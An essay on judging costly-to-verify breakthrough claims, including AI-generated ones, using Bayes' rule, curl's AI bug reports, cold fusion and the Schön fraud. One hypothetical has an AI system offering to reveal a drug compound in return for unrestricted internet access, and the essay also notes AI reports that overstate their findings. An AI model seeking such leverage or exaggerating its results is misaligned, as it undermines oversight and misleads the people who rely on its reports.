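# How institutions should evaluate breakthrough claims from advanced AI that are costly to verify

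## Why some claims cost more to check than to make

Many claims are easy to check. For example, anyone can confirm a stated product by multiplying its factors. Other claims take far more work to check than to make. Claiming that a new drug works takes seconds, but testing that claim in a trial takes years and millions of dollars. Governments, funders and journals have long used peer review, replication, audits and staged funding to deal with this gap.

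AI systems have widened the gap between how hard it is to make a claim and how hard it is to check it. They now produce mathematical proofs, biological findings and reports of security flaws, some of which outsiders can check only slowly, at great expense or not at all. The claimant (the person, company or AI system making the claim) may also want something, such as money, access, permission or quick action. A bundled claim is a claimed result that comes with a request of this kind. Institutions have to decide what to do about a claim that would be very valuable if true, before anyone knows whether it is.

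In a hypothetical case, an AI system reports to a health ministry that a compound treats a common disease. The report took a few dollars of computing to produce, but a decisive trial would cost $20 million. The trial is the main part of the cost of checking, which is the money, time and expertise needed to find out whether a claim is true. If the report is right, the treatment is worth $10 billion. Acting on it means spending $500 million on factories and stock, all of which would be wasted if the compound does nothing. The ministry can act on the report, test it or ignore it.

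### Three reasons a claim goes unchecked

In the ministry's case, the obstacle is expense. People know how to run the test, but somebody has to pay for it and wait for the result. Cory-Wright points out in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review cannot easily expand as fast as AI generates ideas.

Other claims go unchecked because the claimant withholds what a checker would need, such as the sample, data, program or method. Checking may then be easy for the claimant but impossible for anyone else, however much they spend. The claimant may have good reasons for withholding, such as protecting a trade secret or keeping a dangerous method from people who would misuse it. But a fraudster can give the same reasons, so secrecy alone helps little in telling true claims from false ones. It helps even less in fields where honest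 claimants often withhold the same things.

Other claims are open to inspection, but hardly anyone is competent to judge them. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe a mathematical result from OpenAI whose proof a computer had checked step by step. Someone still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the original question as mathematicians understood it. The statement was 223 lines long, "an afternoon's work for the right reader", yet after four weeks of public dispute Kallel and El Louadi could find no verdict from a qualified specialist. Money helps less here than with a drug trial, because specialists take years to train and may have other priorities.

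The right remedy depends on which obstacle prevents a claim from being checked. Paying for a larger trial is useless if the company will not hand over the compound, and full publication achieves little if only a few people in the world can follow the work.

### Testimony and extraordinary claims

Until an institution can check a claim, it has to decide how far to trust the claimant. David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that trust in testimony rests only on experience. People have found that reports usually match the facts, and that human beings tend to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught in a falsehood. Hume thought a report was weaker if the witnesses contradicted each other, were few or of doubtful character, had "an interest in what they affirm", or spoke either with hesitation or with "too violent asseverations". A report is also weaker if the event is strange, because the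 experience that supports trust in witnesses then has to be weighed against experience of how the world normally works.

Hume proposed judging a report of a miracle by asking whether it is more probable that the witness should "deceive or be deceived" or that the event really happened. Testimony is enough only when "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event. Because this test covers honest error as well as lying, institutions can ask how often an AI system's reports are wrong without first settling whether it can lie.

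Following Hume's rule can mean rejecting a true claim, as in one of his own examples. An Indian prince refused to believe the first accounts of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned justly, since he had never seen anything like it. But the prince was wrong, and a trip to a colder country would have settled the question.

The modern form of the idea is "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised in 1979. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces it through the mathematician Laplace to Hume, and complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary". People have since used the phrase to dismiss work that is merely unorthodox. Deming's example is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid impact caused a sudden cooling 12,900 years ago, which critics rejected as an extraordinary claim although sediments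 of that date contain glass spherules and extra iridium. He would reserve the word for claims that a massive body of evidence directly contradicts.

Deming is right about the abuse, but his definition is too narrow for the ministry. Although a new drug contradicts no law of nature, most candidate drugs fail, and the ministry would be foolish to ignore that.

### Bayes' rule and the ministry's decision

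Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that mathematicians worked out after Hume wrote, puts his argument and Sagan's maxim on a single scale:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds before the claim come from the base rate, the share of claims of a given kind that have turned out true. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. An extraordinary claim is one with a low base rate, and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a high likelihood ratio. These definitions address one of Deming's worries, because they don't require a second kind of evidence.

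Someone could claim of any candidate compound that it treats a particular disease. Suppose this is true of 1 in 1,000 candidates, and that an AI would make the claim for 90% of compounds that work and 5% of those that do not, a likelihood ratio of 18. Among 100,000 compounds, 100 work, and the AI makes the claim for 90 of them. It also makes the claim for 4,995 of the 99,900 that do not work. Of its 5,085 claims, 90 are true, or about 1.8%.

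So a system that gets at least nine in ten compounds right, of either sort, still produces reports that are wrong 98 times in 100. Looking only at the accuracy and ignoring the rarity is what psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (Millican, 2025) credits Hume with implicitly identifying it, and draws a comparison with testing for a genetic condition that afflicts one person in a million, where most positive results are false alarms even if the test is very accurate.

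Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, writes Hume's condition out in full. A report makes an event more likely than not exactly when

P(event) > P(report if no event) × P(no event) / P(report if event)

With the ministry's figures, the likelihood ratio must exceed 999, so the AI would have to make this claim falsely less than about 0.09% of the time, rather than the 5% assumed in the example. Earman accepts this condition but rejects the stronger conclusion, which Hume seems at times to draw, that no testimony could ever establish a miracle. Strong enough evidence can overcome any base rate above zero. Physicists spend a good deal of money looking for proton decay, which nobody has ever observed, and that would be hard to understand if its probability were zero.

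A probability of 1.8% does not yet tell the ministry what to do. If it acts at once, it spends $500 million for a 1.8% chance of $10 billion, which is worth about $177 million. The expected loss is about $320 million. If it tests first, it spends $20 million for certain and the $500 million only if the trial succeeds. The 1.8% chance of a net $9.5 billion is worth about $168 million, so the expected gain is about $148 million. (This assumes that the trial never errs and that the ministry cares about averages, neither of which is quite true of real trials or real ministries.)

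Acting without a test breaks even if the claim has a 5% chance of being true. Testing first breaks even at about 0.2% and remains the better choice until the chance reaches 96%. Anywhere in that range, the ministry can pay for the trial without deciding whether it believes the claim. This is also the best reply to the fear that demanding strong evidence stifles new ideas. The ministry demands strong evidence before spending $500 million, but it can spend $20 million to test a claim that is unlikely to be true.

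Even if the treatment were so urgent that waiting for a trial destroyed half its value, testing first would still gain about $60 million on average, and acting at once would still lose about $320 million.

### What a request does to the evidence

Richard Price, the contemporary of Hume who arranged the publication of Bayes' essay, objected that improbability alone does not weaken testimony. When a newspaper reports that ticket 11,423 has won the lottery, readers believe it. They believe it just as readily if the lottery sold ten times as many tickets, although that ticket was then ten times less likely to win.

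Bayes' rule explains why he was right about the lottery. Suppose there are a million tickets and the newspaper prints the wrong number once in a hundred draws. Its errors are spread over all the other numbers, so the chance that it would wrongly print 11,423 is about one in a hundred million. The chance that 11,423 wins and is correctly printed is about one in a million, roughly a hundred times higher, so the report is 99% likely to be true. Millican makes a related point against Hume, that the maxim works for a yes-or-no test, which can be wrong in only one way, but fails when a report can be wrong in several ways.

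But if the printer owns ticket 11,423 and every false report names that ticket, the chance that this report is true drops to roughly 1 in 10,000, even though the paper is wrong no more often than before. Earman recounts that Price conceded that improbable events damage testimony mainly by tempting people to deceive. A breakthrough claim is much more like the printer's ticket than like a random number, because the false claims most likely to reach a ministry are those that bring the claimant money or access.

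Suppose the AI's report ends with a request, and that when something depends on claims of this kind, they appear 30% of the time even if the treatment does not work.

| | Nothing asked in return | Something asked in return |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the claim if the treatment works | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of the claim if it does not | 5% | 30% |
| Likelihood ratio | 18 | 3 |
| Probability that the claim is true | 1.8% | 0.3% |
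| Expected result of acting at once | −$323 million | −$470 million |
| Expected result of testing first | +$148 million | +$8 million |

The test barely pays, and once the rate of false claims passes about 43% it does not pay at all.

The 30% is an assumption, and real figures for the effect of a motive are scarce. One suggestive case is curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet, which stopped paying a bounty for reports of security flaws in January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's notice, in which the maintainers said the bounty created "too strong incentives" to invent flaws and the resulting reports overloaded them. By April, curl's founder Daniel Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15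 or 16%, at about double the volume of 2025. The recovery is consistent with the bounty having encouraged false reports, but the size of that effect is unknown because the AI tools that reporters used were improving over the same months.

How much a request should trouble the ministry also depends on what it is for.

The AI, or the company that runs it, may ask the ministry for the $20 million to run the trial. The ministry can then lose at most $20 million, and it gets an answer. If someone other than the claimant runs the trial and the money can't be spent on anything else, a claimant who knew the claim was false would gain little by asking, so the rate of false claims may stay close to 5%.

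The request may instead be to start building the factories now. That is worthwhile only if the claim is true, so the full 5% threshold applies, and a claim with a 1.8% probability of being true falls short even before allowing for the motive. Such requests tend to come with talk of urgency, because a delay long enough for a trial would remove the need to take anyone's word.

A request can also be unrelated to the claim. The AI system might offer to name the compound in return for unrestricted access to the internet, or a company with a promising drug might ask for an exemption from an unrelated safety rule. Proof that the compound works would not be evidence that the access or the exemption is safe. The ministry should decide on the request separately, by asking whether it would grant the same request to a claimant with no drug to offer. The request also gives the claimant a motive to lie,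 which lowers the probability that the drug works.

Real requests often combine funding for a test with funding for something else. If someone asks for $60 million to run a $20 million trial, it helps to separate the cost of the trial from the other $40 million before judging the request. The later discussion of requests from AI systems themselves draws on the theory of strategic communication, which examines whether a claimant's statements can be informative when the two sides want different things.

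### Why AI changes the problem

Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that a plausible paper once took so much skill and labour to produce that the effort screened out many unreliable ones. Few people went to such trouble with nothing to report, which kept the rate of false claims down. AI removes that effort, so a paper that looks the same as one from 2020 is now weaker evidence for its claims. Checking has not become correspondingly easier. Ma cites benchmarks in which automated systems found far too few of the significant errors in scientific manuscripts to serve as a filter.

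Kallel and El Louadi express the imbalance as two rates. An AI developer can produce claims at a rate equal to its budget divided by the cost of generating one. A field can audit them at a rate equal to its available expert hours divided by the hours each audit takes. As generation gets cheaper, the first rate grows without limit while the second stays the same.

Suppose the ministry receives 1,000 reports like the one above, with no requests attached. About 18 are true, and each of the 1,000 is worth a trial on its own merits. If the country's hospitals can run ten such trials a year, testing them all would take a century and would turn up a real treatment about once every five or six years. The ministry would therefore need to decide which reports to test first.

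Ma doubts that using AI to check claims will be enough, even as systems improve. A better generator lets one person produce many more claims, but a checker has to work through them one at a time. Careless or dishonest users can also keep using any unreliable tool that passes the existing filters. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, adds that an AI checker also needs to be checked.

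Results from mathematics are more encouraging. *QED* (2026) reports that in tests of an open-source system for writing proofs, an automated verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and human experts then accepted all 17. With so few accepted proofs, the true error rate among them could be as high as about 16%, and we don't know how many sound proofs the verifier rejected. Still, it spared the experts from reading the other 197. No comparable check exists for the ministry's compound, which someone has to test in patients.

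The receiver cannot judge a claim by how convincing the report sounds. Hume observed that eloquence at its height leaves little room for reason, and a language model can be eloquent about anything. Confident wording makes a claim more probable only if the system uses it less often when it is wrong. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes Stenberg on an example from May 2026. An Anthropic model's report on curl listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities", and he found the word "confirmed" a little amusing because the AI had done the confirming. People who submit AI-written reports also exaggerate. When curl offered a bounty, every report was labelled critical, Stenberg told the Linux news site LWN, and when he required reporters to declare their use of AI, they did so for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it.

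Mo explains the difference between human and AI witnesses much as Hume does. People trust a colleague's account because the colleague has a reputation to lose, can face sanctions and can answer questions. An AI agent has no career, and its answers about its own reasoning may not reflect what it did. This seems right about the agent but too pessimistic overall, because the company behind the agent has a reputation and can face sanctions. A system that makes many claims also builds a track record, which anyone who keeps count can use.

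In November 2026, an Anthropic scanner sent curl's maintainers 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one proposed a fix that would have created the flaw it warned about. The base rate depends heavily on how the claim is defined, since 11% of the reports correctly identified a vulnerability but 91% correctly identified something that needed fixing. Checking the reports took the maintainers days of hard work, partly because the reports were so long.

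A share like 11% already accounts for the claimant's errors. It replaces the 1.8% in the ministry's calculation, and also applying a likelihood ratio for the report itself would count the same evidence twice.

Such a record is informative only if it includes the number of attempts. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an exercise in which an AI system screened 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. After expert review, 13 counted as addressed. The system had apparently solved five by itself, and the other eight already had solutions in the literature. Someone who heard only about the five could not have known that the system had screened 700. Kallel and El Louadi make the same complaint about the OpenAI results they examined, which included a cost per problem but not the number of problems attempted. Records also become outdated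 quickly. Curl's maintainers closed their bounty over worthless reports, but about two months later they were receiving mostly good ones. A ministry relying on last year's base rate would have first overestimated the quality of the reports and then underestimated it.

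## Cold fusion in 1989: a claim that came with a request for public money

On 23 March 1989 two chemists, Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton, told a press conference in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, powers the sun. Physicists had spent 30 years and perhaps $10 billion trying to make it a source of energy, mostly with machines that heat hydrogen to millions of degrees. Five weeks after the announcement, the University of Utah asked Congress for $25 million to $40 million.

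The apparatus was simple. Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask* describes a thin piece of palladium inside a grid of platinum wire, in a glass jar of heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. An electric current split the water and drove deuterium into the palladium, which absorbs it readily. Pons and Fleischmann said a cell could give out four times as much power in heat as it took in as electricity. They also reported neutrons, which would be a sign of a nuclear reaction.

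### An announcement without a recipe

The two chemists had sent a short paper to a chemistry journal on 11 March, but it had not yet appeared. Their rival Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, had been detecting very small numbers of neutrons in similar experiments, but no extra heat. According to Physics Today, the two teams agreed to mail their papers to *Nature* together from Salt Lake City airport on 24 March. The press conference came a day earlier, and Jones considered the agreement broken.

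*A test-tube mirage*, an article in the Brazilian science magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP*, reports that Fleischmann later blamed the early announcement on the University of Utah, which wanted to patent the discovery and profit from it.

Laboratories around the world immediately tried to repeat the experiment, but they lacked the details. Some researchers worked out the size of the cell from newspaper photographs. A Caltech group guessed one of the ingredients wrong. A team of nearly 40 at MIT started each day by "reviewing the rumors".

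Members of Congress asked about this at a hearing on 26 April, transcribed in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Recent Developments in Fusion Energy Research* (1989). Pons answered that chemists often announce a result once a journal has accepted it. Fleischmann added that preliminary papers never contain full experimental details, and that he and Pons had advised anyone who asked.

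The missing experimental details probably did more damage than the early announcement. Publicity got hundreds of laboratories checking the claim within days, much faster than a journal article would have. But many of them were testing their own guesses about the experiment, so a failure could mean either that the effect did not exist or that they had built the wrong cell. The checking was also expensive, even though the apparatus was no more elaborate than a first-year chemistry student might use. The government panel that later reviewed the claim used an estimate of $30 million for experiments in the United States alone. Full instructions would probably have produced a clearer answer for less money.

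### The requests for money

Utah's legislature acted first, voting $5 million for fusion research on 7 April, 15 days after the press conference. Only three members voted against it. Deseret News' *Fusion Funds Utah Legislature OKs 5 Million to Further Breakthrough Research* quotes the governor's warning, taken from scripture, that "hesitation may mean you are damned". The money included $500,000 for patents and legal work. The law forbade any spending until other scientists had confirmed the experiment. It also required the council in charge of the money to set a deadline for confirmation, after which unspent money would return to the state.

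At the hearing in Washington, the university's president, Chase Peterson, proposed using federal money to help create a $100 million cold fusion institute in Utah. Engineering and commercial development would proceed alongside scientific confirmation, which he compared to constructing a building's upper floors while still working on the basement.

This was a bundled claim, and the request was for much more money than checking it would cost. Pons and Fleischmann could already get ordinary research money. The Energy Department had been about to give them $322,000, and when its cheque was slow to arrive, they withdrew and got $1.2 million from the Office of Naval Research.

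Ira Magaziner, a business consultant who helped the university without a fee, said he had no idea whether the discovery was real, but he argued for funding it before it was proven. He told the committee that the country would lose a couple of million dollars if the claim turned out to be false within a year. Japan and Europe might capture an industry worth billions, he said, if the claim was true and America waited.

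His argument leaves out the probability that the claim is true, and it treats a short delay as if it meant losing the whole industry. Suppose leading the industry would be worth $10 billion to the United States, and waiting six months for test results would lose 5% of that, or $500 million. Committing $25 million at once is better than waiting only if the claim has at least a 5% chance of being true. If waiting would lose the entire $10 billion, a 0.25% chance is enough. The case for committing the money at once therefore depends almost entirely on urgency, and Magaziner's evidence for urgency was mainly that Japanese companies had also started working on cold fusion.

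Congress did not provide the money. A House subcommittee had voted to move $5 million from conventional fusion research to cold fusion, but the full committee refused.

Utah spent its money despite the condition in its law. In July 1989 the state council conditionally approved $4.5 million of spending, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tentative OK for Cold Fusion Funds* reported. That same month a federal panel's draft report found no convincing evidence for the claim. The university opened a National Cold Fusion Institute, which closed on 30 June 1991 when the state money ran out and expected federal and industry grants had not arrived. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Epitaph Written to Cold-Fusion Follies*, Peterson resigned after a scandal over $500,000 of university funds that he had passed to the institute as an "anonymous" donation.

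### Heat, neutrons and the missing control

The main evidence for cold fusion came from calorimetry, the measurement of heat. The current in the cell splits heavy water into deuterium and oxygen gas. In an open cell these gases escape and carry chemical energy away, so the experimenter has to allow for it:

expected heat = (voltage − 1.527 volts) × current

Any heat above the expected amount counts as excess. Suppose a cell runs at 5 volts and 1 ampere. It takes in 5 watts, and about 1.5 watts leaves with the gases, so the expected heat is about 3.5 watts. But if a third of the gas recombines into water before it escapes, the recombination returns about half a watt to the cell as heat. The experimenter then measures an excess of about 10% of the input power without any fusion.

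The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), the federal panel's final report, points out that most of the claimed excesses were considerably smaller than the correction for escaping gas. Closed cells avoid this problem by deliberately recombining all the gas, and most experimenters who used them found no excess heat. Many groups had also measured power over a short period rather than total energy. A cell that absorbs energy for days and releases it in a few hours can seem to produce more than it takes in.

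However, some groups reported occasional bursts of heat that the panel did not understand and could not attribute to calibration errors alone.

A control cell, identical except for ordinary water in place of heavy water, would have helped. If it had shown the same excess heat, the cause would probably have been a measurement error or ordinary chemistry. The panel's table of results lists Utah's controls as "none". When a congressman asked about ordinary water, Fleischmann replied that he and Pons did not wish to be drawn into that discussion.

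The neutrons were a bigger problem. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they produce either helium-3 and a neutron or tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen) and a proton, in roughly equal numbers. One watt of fusion power therefore produces about a trillion neutrons a second. Pons and Fleischmann had detected about a billion times fewer than fusion would have released in producing the heat they reported. Pons agreed at the hearing that the expected number would have been lethal and proposed that an unknown nuclear process was making heat without neutrons.

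That answer made the claim more extraordinary. Fusion now had to happen at room temperature, where the electrical repulsion between nuclei should prevent it, and also yield products different from those of every fusion reaction physicists had measured. Even a new process would have had to leave helium or tritium behind. By November 1989 researchers had examined several electrodes for helium and reported none. Some groups had found tritium, but far too little to account for the heat.

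Even the evidence for the few neutrons was weak. When water captures neutrons, it gives off gamma rays of 2.2 million electronvolts, and Pons and Fleischmann presented a peak in their gamma-ray measurements as evidence of this. The Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold*, a defence of the field by one of its researchers, recounts that their draft put the peak at about 2.5 million. After someone pointed out the discrepancy to Fleischmann, the published version showed it at 2.2 million. MIT scientists then showed that the peak was half as wide as it should have been and lacked another feature that real gamma rays would produce in the detector.

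### What other laboratories found

The panel's table includes three of the best-known attempts to repeat the experiment. One was at Harwell, Britain's main atomic research laboratory, where Fleischmann gave the team some help at the start.

| Group | Heavy-water tests | Controls | Excess heat | Fusion products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 9 cells | None | 5–111% of input | Neutrons and tritium reported |
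| Caltech | 5 cells | Ordinary water | None | No neutrons, tritium or helium |
| MIT | Over 200 hours | Ordinary water | None | No neutrons or tritium |
| Harwell | 11 cells, up to 33 days | Ordinary water; platinum in place of palladium | None | No neutrons, tritium or gamma rays |

An experiment that detects no fusion can only set an upper limit on how much occurred, based on the smallest signal its instruments would have picked up. The panel concluded that the more careful searches for fusion products had put this limit well below the levels claimed in the first positive reports. Even the neutrons Jones reported, if they were real, were about a trillion times too few to explain measurable heat.

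In all, the panel listed five groups with published or submitted results showing excess heat and 13 with results showing none. But how much should a failure count against an effect that appears only some of the time? *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026), a history sympathetic to cold fusion, cites a report that Pons and Fleischmann saw excess heat in only 10–20% of their palladium cathodes, and that MIT had tested just one.

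If that is right, MIT's result is very weak evidence against the effect, because a single cathode would show nothing 80–90% of the time even if the effect were real. The three groups' results are stronger evidence together. If they tested 17 cathodes, and each had the same chance of working as Utah's, all 17 would fail between 2% and 17% of the time if the effect were real. That makes the failures about 6 to 44 times more probable if there is no effect. Two other groups in the table, in Berlin and Idaho, tested about 30 more cells and found no excess. With those included, the probability that every cell would fail if the effect were real drops below 1%.

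Defenders of cold fusion say the cathodes were not equally good, because most laboratories got too little deuterium into the palladium or prepared the metal wrongly. Messinger and colleagues argue that these experiments were not replications, because nobody outside Utah had the full procedure. They have a point, and Pons and Fleischmann could have avoided the dispute by publishing the full procedure.

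There is some evidence that missing details did not fully explain the failures to replicate. Fleischmann told Congress he would be worried if others could not reproduce the results in Utah's own apparatus. The panel found that when groups reporting excess heat gave complete cells or materials to other laboratories, those laboratories in most cases could not confirm the heat.

### The Energy Department's two reviews

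By the start of May most physicists had rejected cold fusion. At a meeting of the American Physical Society in Baltimore, eight of the nine main speakers declared it dead. The Energy Department's review finished six months later. The chemist Glenn Seaborg, who had briefed President Bush at his request, urged the energy secretary to appoint a committee of experts.

The panel's report lists 23 members, including nuclear physicists, electrochemists and materials scientists. They read published and private reports, visited six laboratories, attended a workshop and held five public meetings, but did no experiments of their own. On their visits, they saw no cell that its owners said was producing excess heat at the time. Two members, Steven Koonin of Caltech and Mark Wrighton of MIT, came from institutions that had already reported failed replications, and Koonin had publicly accused Pons and Fleischmann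 of incompetence "and perhaps delusion". Including them made the panel easier to accuse of bias.

In November 1989 the panel reported that it had found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would provide a useful source of energy, or that any of the unexplained heat came from a nuclear process. It recommended against special funding or a cold fusion research centre, but was "sympathetic toward modest support" for careful experiments within existing programmes. It advised laboratories to use closed cells, exchange materials, and look for heat and fusion products in the same cell at the same time.

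Norman Ramsey, a Nobel laureate and one of the two chairmen, threatened to resign unless the report included a more cautious preamble. The preamble says that nobody could yet prove or disprove every claim, because supporters could dismiss any good experiment that found nothing as "merely not working for unknown reasons". Ramsey meant to soften the report, but he also identified a serious weakness in the claim. If no failed experiment can count against an effect, its supporters have to show when it will appear.

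In late 2003 a group of cold fusion researchers asked the Department of Energy to review the evidence again. The department's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) summarises the opinions of 18 reviewers, nine of whom commented by mail and nine after a day of presentations. They split about evenly on whether the excess heat was real. Two-thirds of those who commented on the evidence for nuclear reactions did not find it conclusive, one was convinced, and the rest were somewhat convinced. Most reviewers, including some who accepted the heat, said the effects were not repeatable and had not grown in more than a decade. Nearly all thought agencies should consider individual, well-designed proposals, but none recommended a dedicated federal programme.

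### Was the claim dismissed too soon?

Google began paying for new experiments in 2015. The programme cost $10 million over four years and supported about 12 projects and 30 researchers, who worked in confidence until they published in *Nature* in 2019. They tried three methods from the 1980s and 1990s, including packing palladium with deuterium, and built very sensitive calorimeters. They found no evidence of cold fusion, but wrote that they could not rule it out because nobody had yet credibly produced the conditions it might need.

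In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher of science Huw Price (2022) argues that someone respectable should have looked into cold fusion sooner. He describes the field as stuck in a "reputation trap". Scientists who take it seriously risk their reputations, so few examine the evidence, and the field stays disreputable. Yet a failure to replicate can justify only a provisional rejection, and wrongly dismissing a source of cheap, clean energy would be a huge loss.

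Price, writing with Messinger and Metzler, uses this to criticize the 1989 panel. They argue that the larger a claim's possible benefit, the less evidence it should need to stay under investigation. They think the panel should have asked whether there was convincing evidence against cold fusion, instead of asking whether there was convincing evidence for it.

But the department needed convincing evidence against cold fusion only if it meant to stop all research. Like the health ministry with its untested drug, it could pay for tests without believing the claim. The panel refused the $100 million institute and left room for modest research, which is roughly what Price's principle requires. His complaint is stronger against what the department did next. The Breakthrough Institute's essay says the department funded no cold fusion projects until 2023, despite both reviews. Stigma also made the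 field's work worse. The physicist David Goodstein observed in 1994 that its researchers felt under siege and had largely stopped criticising one another.

A large possible benefit can't justify unlimited testing. If cold fusion would be worth $1 trillion, a $10 million programme pays for itself on average when its chance of success is more than 1 in 100,000. Any claim with a big enough prize could meet that standard, however poor the evidence. Funders therefore have to compare cold fusion with other uses of the same money, and the chance that it works falls with each careful experiment that finds nothing.

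The best reason to doubt cold fusion is that researchers have repeatedly announced methods that others could not get to work. In 1993, researchers reported that excess heat nearly always appeared once the palladium held more than 0.85 deuterium atoms for each palladium atom. In 2004, proponents told the Energy Department that they could reproduce the effect "at will" under the right conditions, but most of the department's reviewers disagreed. In 2021, ARPA-E, the department's agency for high-risk energy research, acknowledged that there was still no widely accepted experiment that worked on demand.

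Apparent confirmation can be very misleading, as it was for Price himself. In a 2015 essay that he reprints in the same paper, he was encouraged by Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working reactor. Physicists had tested the device and reported large amounts of excess heat, Rossi had a US patent, and an industrialist had invested. Price did not call this evidence conclusive. According to Messinger and colleagues, nobody in the field had released a working prototype by 2026.

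Public funders have nevertheless returned to the field. The European Union gave nearly €10 million to two projects that ran from 2020 to 2024, and in 2023 ARPA-E announced about $10 million for eight more. ARPA-E put more weight on neutrons and other radiation than on heat, because radiation is much better evidence of a nuclear reaction. Researchers have established that surrounding metal can make fusion at low energies more likely, though not by enough to explain most of the reported effects. Messinger and colleagues, two of whom belong to a team that ARPA-E funds, find the early results encouraging, but they say only that the programme might produce an experiment that other laboratories could reliably repeat.

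## Jan Hendrik Schön at Bell Labs: a trusted source whose results could not be repeated

Most physicists rejected cold fusion within six weeks. A decade later, physicists took about two years to discover that Jan Hendrik Schön, a young German physicist at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, had been making up data. Unlike the University of Utah, Schön asked for no public money. His claims also fitted accepted theory, and he worked at one of the world's most admired laboratories.

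Schön arrived at Bell Labs in 1998 from the University of Konstanz. He worked under Bertram Batlogg, a respected expert on superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance. Their colleague Christian Kloc grew very pure crystals of organic (carbon-based) molecules. Schön's job was to turn the crystals into transistors and measure them.

### What Schön claimed

In the kind of transistor Schön studied, a metal electrode called the gate sits on a thin insulating layer above the crystal. A voltage on the gate draws electric charge to the crystal's surface, which lets current flow. Organic crystals normally conduct poorly, but Schön reported that with enough charge they could do almost anything the best inorganic materials could. In 2000 he reported superconductivity in crystals of carbon-60, an organic laser, and the quantum Hall effect, which normally requires extremely pure semiconductors.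 In 2001 he reported a superconducting plastic and a transistor whose working part was a single layer of molecules.

Farrar (2002), in *For whom the Bell tolls?*, counts 74 papers by Schön in two and a half years, 15 of them in *Nature* and *Science*. Schön averaged one paper every 12 days, with no technician or students.

The claims were bold but not absurd. Physicists had known since 1991 that carbon-60 becomes a superconductor when other atoms, such as potassium, donate about three electrons to each molecule. Schön said he had supplied the electrons with a gate instead. Natelson (2018), in *Looking back on the Schön affair*, a memoir by a physicist who was at Bell Labs at the time, calls this plausible. The hard part was getting enough charge onto the surface:

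charge per unit area = permittivity of the insulator × electric field

Permittivity is a property of the material, and too strong a field destroys the insulator. Natelson calculates that silicon dioxide, a standard insulator, allows at most about 2 × 10¹³ electrons per square centimetre. Schön claimed more than ten times as many. He said that he had used aluminium oxide, laid down by an old machine in Konstanz, and that it survived fields several times stronger than anyone else had achieved with that material.

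Physicists therefore had some theoretical reason to expect interesting effects at these charge densities, but only Schön appeared able to reach them. To test his most spectacular results, others first had to reproduce his insulator.

### Why exposure took two years

Other scientists could not examine Schön's devices. According to Farrar, John Singleton at Oxford tried to obtain one and failed. Ball writes in *Philip Ball asks if fraud is a result of communication breakdowns* that when colleagues asked to see the devices under a microscope, Schön kept "forgetting" to bring them until they stopped asking. None of his collaborators or managers demanded to see a device working.

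He shared instructions more freely. When Natelson, by then at Rice University, asked in May 2001 how to make the insulator, Schön sent a friendly reply with power settings and distances, all of which now appear to be made up. Pons and Fleischmann had left other laboratories to guess at their method. False instructions can do more harm than missing ones, because people who follow them and fail are likely to blame themselves.

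Natelson and a student spent months making plastic transistors whose performance varied by a factor of 1,000 for no obvious reason. When Natelson presented this work in March 2002, Batlogg told him he would get there soon. David Goodstein explains in *In the matter of J Hendrik Schön* (2002) that results in this field depended heavily on the skill and luck of whoever prepared the sample. A failure with any one sample therefore did not show that the original result was wrong.

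Salon's *Big trouble in the world of “Big Physics”* (2002) cites an unattributed estimate that 100 groups were working on Schön's results, and puts the cost of trying to reproduce them at tens of millions of dollars. Some of those groups may not have attempted a full replication. Some doctoral students had based their research on his findings, and some junior professors were relying on them to win tenure.

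As with cold fusion, the failures would have been much stronger evidence together than individually. But laboratories that suspect their own technique seldom publish their failures, and many of these failures were not independent because the groups lacked the same insulating layer. Failures to reproduce effects that did not seem to need such high charge densities were more telling, and Natelson recalls that by March 2002 nobody had reproduced those either.

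Reputation made people more willing to accept Schön's results. The physicist Richard Greene told Salon that people accepted the work partly because Batlogg and Bell Labs stood behind it. When Natelson raised technical objections with people close to Schön, a standard response was "But he's a genius". Managers were worried about the collapsing share price of Lucent, Bell Labs' parent company, and had reasons to welcome good news. David Kaiser's 2009 American Scientist review of a book on the case reports that Lucent's chief executive promoted Schön's work to investors.

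The journals were also keen to publish Schön's work. According to Kaiser's review, *Science* published his papers more than 25% faster than its average, and at least once accepted a paper on a single referee's report, against its written policy. In December 2001 Paul Solomon of IBM and colleagues wrote to *Nature* questioning the reasoning in one paper. Farrar reports that the journal did not dispute their points but declined to publish the letter. A *Nature* editor insisted that Schön's papers had gone through the same rigorous review as any others.

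### Identical noise

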